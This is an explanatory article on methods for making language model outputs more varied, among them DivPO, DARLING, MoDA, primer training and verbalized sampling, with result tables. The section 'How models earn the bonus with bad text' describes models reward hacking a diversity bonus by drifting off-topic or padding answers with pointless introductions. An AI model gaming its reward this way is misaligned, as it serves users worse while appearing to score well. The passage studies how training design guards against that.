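DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A common way to get them is to have the model write several answers, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. If the mugging joke always scores slightly above the rest, it is the better answer in every pair, and training keeps making it more probable.

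*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the training step but changes how the program picks the pairs. The method, DivPO, puts answers that score within a threshold ρ of the highest score in a good pool and those within ρ of the lowest score in a bad pool, where ρ is a percentage of the range between those two scores. The program then pairs the most unusual answer in the good pool with the most common answer in the bad pool. It can judge how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, by how rare its words are among the other answers, or by asking a language model.

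Suppose ten coffee jokes score between 0 and 10, and ρ is 25%. The mugging joke scores 10 and appears four times, while a joke about cold brew scores 8 and appears once. Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer the mugging joke, but DivPO would pick the cold brew joke because it is rarer and within 2.5 points of the top. If ρ is zero, only the highest and lowest scores qualify, and the two methods are the same.

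Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on a task where variety is easy to count. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job, and collected 10,000 answers. The model named more than 10% of these people Astrid. They measured variety as the number of different names, cities or jobs per valid answer. Training with DivPO produced up to 30% more variety than the original model and up to 46% more than DPO.

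No name is better than another in this task, so the extra variety is almost certainly an improvement. Whether variety improves stories is harder to judge. In the story test, models only had to produce five keywords to go with a title, partly because variety in longer texts is difficult to measure. Length can also distort the choice of pairs, so *Diverse, not Short* (2025) proposes a similar method that controls for length.

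*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) builds novelty, diversity, surprise and quality into preference training. On NoveltyBench, a set of 100 requests that each have many good answers, its models gave more novel answers than a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the SFT model's answers scored somewhat higher for quality. Both scores came from automatic measures.

### Rewarding answers as a group

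DivPO uses variety to select examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put it into the reward itself, which makes the reward a set-level objective. Their method, DARLING, has the model write eight answers to each prompt. A classifier trained on human judgements then predicts, for each pair of answers, whether they mean the same thing, and the program groups the equivalent ones. Each answer's reward is

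reward = quality score × share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning

Li and colleagues illustrate the grouping with four short jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its share is 2/3. The other two jokes differ from all the rest, so each has a share of 1. The quality scores in this table are invented to show the effect.

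| Joke | Quality score | Share that differ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug joke | 9 | 2/3 | 6 |
| Bug joke, reworded | 9 | 2/3 | 6 |
| A different joke | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| A weak but different joke | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The good unusual joke now gets the highest reward, and the weak one still gets the lowest. Multiplying only works if the scores are positive. If every joke scored −1, the repeated bug jokes would get −0.67 and the others −1, so training would favour the bug jokes. A developer therefore has to put the scores on a positive scale before multiplying.

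The next table compares DARLING with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that here used only the quality score. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, comes from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4o judged the answers. The last column gives the average number of distinct answers to a NoveltyBench request.

| Model and training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
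| Llama 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B, DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Ordinary training more than halved the smaller model's variety, while DARLING slightly increased it and produced better answers according to the judge. Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding variety makes the model explore more during training and so find better answers. DARLING also improved accuracy on competition mathematics.

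Part of the gain in distinct answers comes from training for the benchmark, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses to count distinct answers. An example from their paper also shows a drawback that the count doesn't measure. A user asks for one suggestion for where to buy a leather wallet and says they don't need to hear the thought process. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. The DARLING version suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of reasons. Li and colleagues treat the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but the user had asked for no reasons.

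### How models earn the bonus with bad text

Making a text look different is much easier than writing a new joke. A model can add an introduction, change the format, switch to another language or ignore the question. If any of these raises the reward, training will make it more common. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a training method, MoDA, designed to prevent it. The model answers each prompt under six numbered roles, with instructions as plain as "You are role 1", and learns to give a different answer in each role. The reward for an answer is

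reward = λ₁ × quality + λ₂ × gate × distance − penalties

The distance is (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity between the answer's embedding and that of the most similar of the other five answers. Using the most similar answer matters because five copies of one joke and a single odd text would have a fairly high average distance, even though repeating the joke adds no variety. The penalties are for excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting.

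The gate is 1 if the answer's reward model score s reaches a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold, the developer scores five answers to the same prompt from the model before training, and calculates

τ = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. Each prompt needs its own threshold because reward scores vary a lot between prompts, and a single cut-off might exclude every answer to one request and none to another. The quality term is

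quality = μ × tanh((s − τ)/σ)

where σ sets how quickly the term changes near the threshold. The tanh function keeps the term between −μ and μ, so an answer gains little by scoring far above the threshold.

An example shows why the gate is needed. Suppose μ and λ₁ are 1 and λ₂ is 10. A good new joke has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to its nearest neighbour, which is typical of answers with different ideas, and an off-topic text has 0.1.

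| Answer | Quality | Distance | Reward without the gate | Reward with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good new joke | 0.8 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Off-topic text | −0.9 | 0.45 | 3.6 | −0.9 |

Without the gate, the model gets a higher reward by ignoring the request. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports the same problem in practice. When the researchers added the two terms together, a small weight on distance produced a modest gain in variety. Weights of 10 and 100 produced much more variety but lowered accuracy on standard tests when the model used its roles. A model trained on distance alone gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy in those roles collapsed.

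With the gate, the method produced 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 from the original model. The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B on NoveltyBench, where a higher average distance between embeddings means more variety.

| Training | Average distance | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.224 | 4.58 |
| DARLING | 0.281 | 5.24 |
| DivPO | 0.380 | 4.87 |
| MoDA | 0.470 | 5.47 |
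| None, with written reasoning | 0.258 | 4.90 |
| DivPO, with written reasoning | 0.327 | 5.06 |
| MoDA, with written reasoning | 0.800 | 3.39 |

Without written reasoning, MoDA did best on both variety and quality. With written reasoning, variety rose greatly, but quality fell by almost a third. On held-out Infinity-Chat requests, the average distance between answers reached 0.91, roughly what one would expect for answers to unrelated requests. Some of those answers had probably drifted from the question despite the gate.

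*Forty Shades of Blue* also reports that MoDA raised average accuracy on seven standard tests from 62.9% to 73.2%. The model took these tests without the numbered roles, so the result shows that training didn't harm its ordinary performance, but doesn't measure the quality of its varied answers. The increase may also overstate the improvement. Another starting model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 16% and 6% on two four-option tests, where guessing would give 25%. Scores this far below chance suggest that models were failing to answer in the expected format, which training could correct without adding knowledge.

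A gate can exclude only answers that the reward model scores low. The reward model in this study gave long answers higher scores, and the language model GLM-4-9B learned to begin with pointless introductions such as "As a model". Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing the introductions raised the score to 3.3, so they account for less than half of the loss.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, use a similar gate but define variety by features a reader would recognise. A language model labels each story's genre, style and tone, and the reward is highest when a group of stories is spread evenly over the categories. People agreed with these labels 90% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (92%). The reward is also higher for stories that share few names with the others. A model could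 exploit this by filling a story with new names, so the researchers cap how many count at the number the original model would normally use.

Labels make the bonus harder to earn with superficial changes, but an even spread is an arbitrary target. With nine genres and nine stories, the bonus is highest when each story has a different genre, even if most readers who chose that prompt would want a mystery.

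### Training a model to write the prompts

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) doubt that rewarding good unusual answers can work for long. If a model earns a high reward for a new joke, it tells that joke more often, and the joke stops being new. Group rewards partly counteract this, because a joke earns less once it is common, but the model still learns particular answers.

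Their alternative leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short piece of advice, called a primer, for each request. The answering model receives the primer along with the request. The second model's reward is higher when the resulting answers are good, different from each other and different from what the answering model would usually write. The reward is also higher when the primers are clear, specific to the request and different from one another. The reward is the product of these terms, so a primer that does very badly on any one of them receives little reward.

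For example, one request was to describe the first thing a time traveller notices in a new era. The primer suggested an object that shouldn't exist in that era, and the answering model described an obsidian tablet with glowing metal in its cracks. DARLING produced a long bulleted analysis. DGRPO, a method that multiplies quality by average embedding distance, produced one line about neon and advertisements. Albalak and colleagues found the same tendencies across prompts, so rewarding difference can make answers too short as well as too long.

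In the main test, each method generated 64 answers to every NoveltyBench request. The researchers discarded answers that scored too low on quality or were too close to the original model's usual answers, then counted the distinct answers that remained.

| Method | Average quality, out of 100 | Distinct answers after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Primers from an untrained model | 91.7 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 7.6 |
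| DARLING | 88.4 | 16.4 |
| Primers from a trained model | 85.7 | 22.8 |

The versions of DGRPO and DARLING in this table were also trained with a reward for departing from the original model's answers, so the comparison is fairly even. The trained primers gave the most distinct answers but lowered average quality from the original model's 90.5. The language model that judged quality gave DARLING's bulleted analysis of the time traveller's first impression 98 out of 100, which suggests that it doesn't penalise unsuitable formats much.

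The primers also worked with models that weren't used in the training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct answers out of 64 rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and the quality score rose from 90 to 94. This helps developers who can't retrain a commercial model but can change its prompts. The drawback is an extra step for every answer.

The evidence for the theory behind the method is weaker. Albalak and colleagues increased the number of answers that DGRPO compared for each prompt from 8 to 64. The answers moved further from the original model's, but their quality fell from 77 to 69 and the number of distinct answers fell too. The theory predicts this result, but we would also expect it if DGRPO's reward put too much weight on distance.

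### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of diversity collapse, offer a remedy that needs no training. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user prompts the model to write five responses to each request and give each one a probability. The model is instructed to sample at random, either from all possible responses or only from those with a probability below 0.10. When asked for a coffee joke, the model then writes five different ones, including one about a latte in therapy and one about cold brew taking a gap year.

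One argument is that training narrows a model's response to each kind of request separately. A model narrowed this way would tend to answer "tell me a joke" with one particular joke, but it could still give a varied answer when asked for a range of jokes, because a range is the most typical answer to that request. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. This is some evidence that the model still has information that doesn't show up in its answers to direct requests.

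The next table shows the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage, and how people in a study rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Thirty people took part for each type of writing.

| Task and measure | Direct request | Request for a list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embedding distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
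| Jokes, embedding distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request, as measured by embeddings. Human raters also found the answers more varied, which is some of the best evidence for any of these methods. But they rated only variety, and a language model scored quality. For jokes, an ordinary request for a list achieved 93% of the improvement in the human ratings.

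Zhang and colleagues also report that, in the Tülu 3 models after DPO, verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety in poems, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. "Recovered" is a generous word because the base model wrote each poem independently, whereas verbalized sampling produces several in one reply, where the model can avoid repeating itself. Some of the base model's variety may also have come from poor poems.

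Later work casts doubt on whether the probabilities matter. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for as many valid answers as possible. They measured diversity coverage, which is the total quality score of all the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible. The table gives the results for 200 answers to each of their NoveltyBench requests.

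| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List of all answers | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| The same list with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 25.5% | 17.5% |

The plain list did best with both models, by a wide margin with GPT-4o. The two studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Embedding distance can rise while the number of good distinct answers stays the same, so coverage is the better measure for a user who wants many usable ideas. Both studies suggest that most of the benefit comes from asking for several answers in one reply.

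Asking a model for a list of answers can lower their quality. When Liu and colleagues asked for all the answers instead of one, the average number of distinct answers out of 50 rose from 13.7 to 27.8 for a randomly chosen model, but the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7. On a second set of requests, the answers were only about a third as long. Answers later in a list also tended to be worse. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that lists and verbalized sampling lowered quality, though less for larger models, and that asking the model to think before writing the list could prevent the loss.

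Jiang and colleagues concluded that making chatbots' answers less alike requires changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this conclusion rested on the failure of one sampling technique, and that prompting reliably makes answers more varied when measured with the same kind of embedding measure.

However, prompting may not be enough to make a model's writing as varied as a base model's. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen and Llama models write stories that began "Once upon a time", and used another model to label features such as the location, genre and main character. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but this trend generally reversed in models with further training. Asking those models for several stories at once increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

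Their own remedy begins in pretraining, where each document starts with a short description of its topic, type and contents, so the model learns to write a description and then a matching text. During SFT, the model sees descriptions of the example answers but doesn't learn to predict them, so it learns how a good answer reads without learning to prefer the topics in the SFT data. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes a description, drawing on the range it learned in pretraining, and then writes the story.

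For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the base model and ordinary SFT. The result is plausible because the method acts at the stage where Karouzos and colleagues found most of the loss. But it is the most expensive remedy, since a developer has to label the pretraining data and train a new model from scratch. Springer and colleagues tested it only on models much smaller than commercial ones.

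### How much variety a task needs

All these methods need a definition of "different", and the right definition depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into eight types and specifies what should differ between answers to each.

| Example request | What should differ |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
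| Name one Spanish-speaking country | The country |
| Roll an imaginary die | The number |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Tell me a riddle | The creative elements |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The views or suggestions |

A variety bonus based on embeddings could reward a wrong answer as well as a useful change of method. For example, a student asking how many divisors 196 has might benefit from seeing all nine listed and then seeing the total calculated from prime factors, but any other total would be wrong. Jain and colleagues therefore have the model classify the request first, then instruct it to vary the right thing, such as the method for a mathematics problem or the tone, genre and point of view for a story.

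They tested these definitions with 22 people, who judged whether pairs of GPT-4o's answers were meaningfully different. Half saw the definition for each type of request and half did not, and the two groups largely agreed. The next table shows how closely automatic measures matched the judgements of people who had not seen the definitions.

| Measure | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|
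| Language models given the definitions | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 |
| Differences in vocabulary | 0.63 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 |

The last figure matters for the training methods because several of them rely on that classifier, or a closely related one, to show that their answers are distinct. The study used only 15 pairs of answers for each of seven types of request. Some pairs also came from prompting GPT-4o to vary exactly what the definitions describe, which may have made the definitions look better than they are.

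Jain and colleagues also argue that the trade-off between variety and quality may result from measuring both wrongly. This is convincing for arithmetic, where different final answers count as variety even though at most one can be right. The argument doesn't explain why long lists contain shorter and weaker answers, or why accuracy in the numbered roles collapsed when MoDA's developers rewarded distance alone.

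*Forty Shades of Blue* offers a simpler way to adjust variety, since its model gives ordinary answers when the prompt leaves out the role number, but someone still has to decide when to include that number. Its example of success also shows that more varied answers can easily fit the request less well. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named six different books, but four had "night" in the title, and one was a crime novel by Michael Connelly that few such lists would include.

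### The same user, week after week

These studies compare many answers to the same request, but they don't follow people who use a more varied chatbot for weeks. The variety across those answers can differ a lot from the variety one person sees over time. Suppose training increases a chatbot's repertoire from two coffee jokes to ten, all equally likely. If the chatbot picks each joke independently, someone who asks for one joke a day still has about a 70% chance of hearing a repeat within five days. A chatbot that kept a record of the jokes it had told this person could avoid repeats for ten days with ten jokes, but for only two days with two.

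The developer also chooses the size of the bonus. DARLING's multiplication, the weights in MoDA's reward and the number of answers in a list all determine how much variety users get, and none is based on data about how much they want. A developer could learn the right amount by giving randomly chosen users different settings for several months and recording what they ask for again, how they rate the answers and whether they keep using the service. Netflix's 60-day comparison of recommenders shows that such experiments are feasible on a large scale. The ratings would need to come from those users, not from hired raters who hadn't seen the earlier answers.
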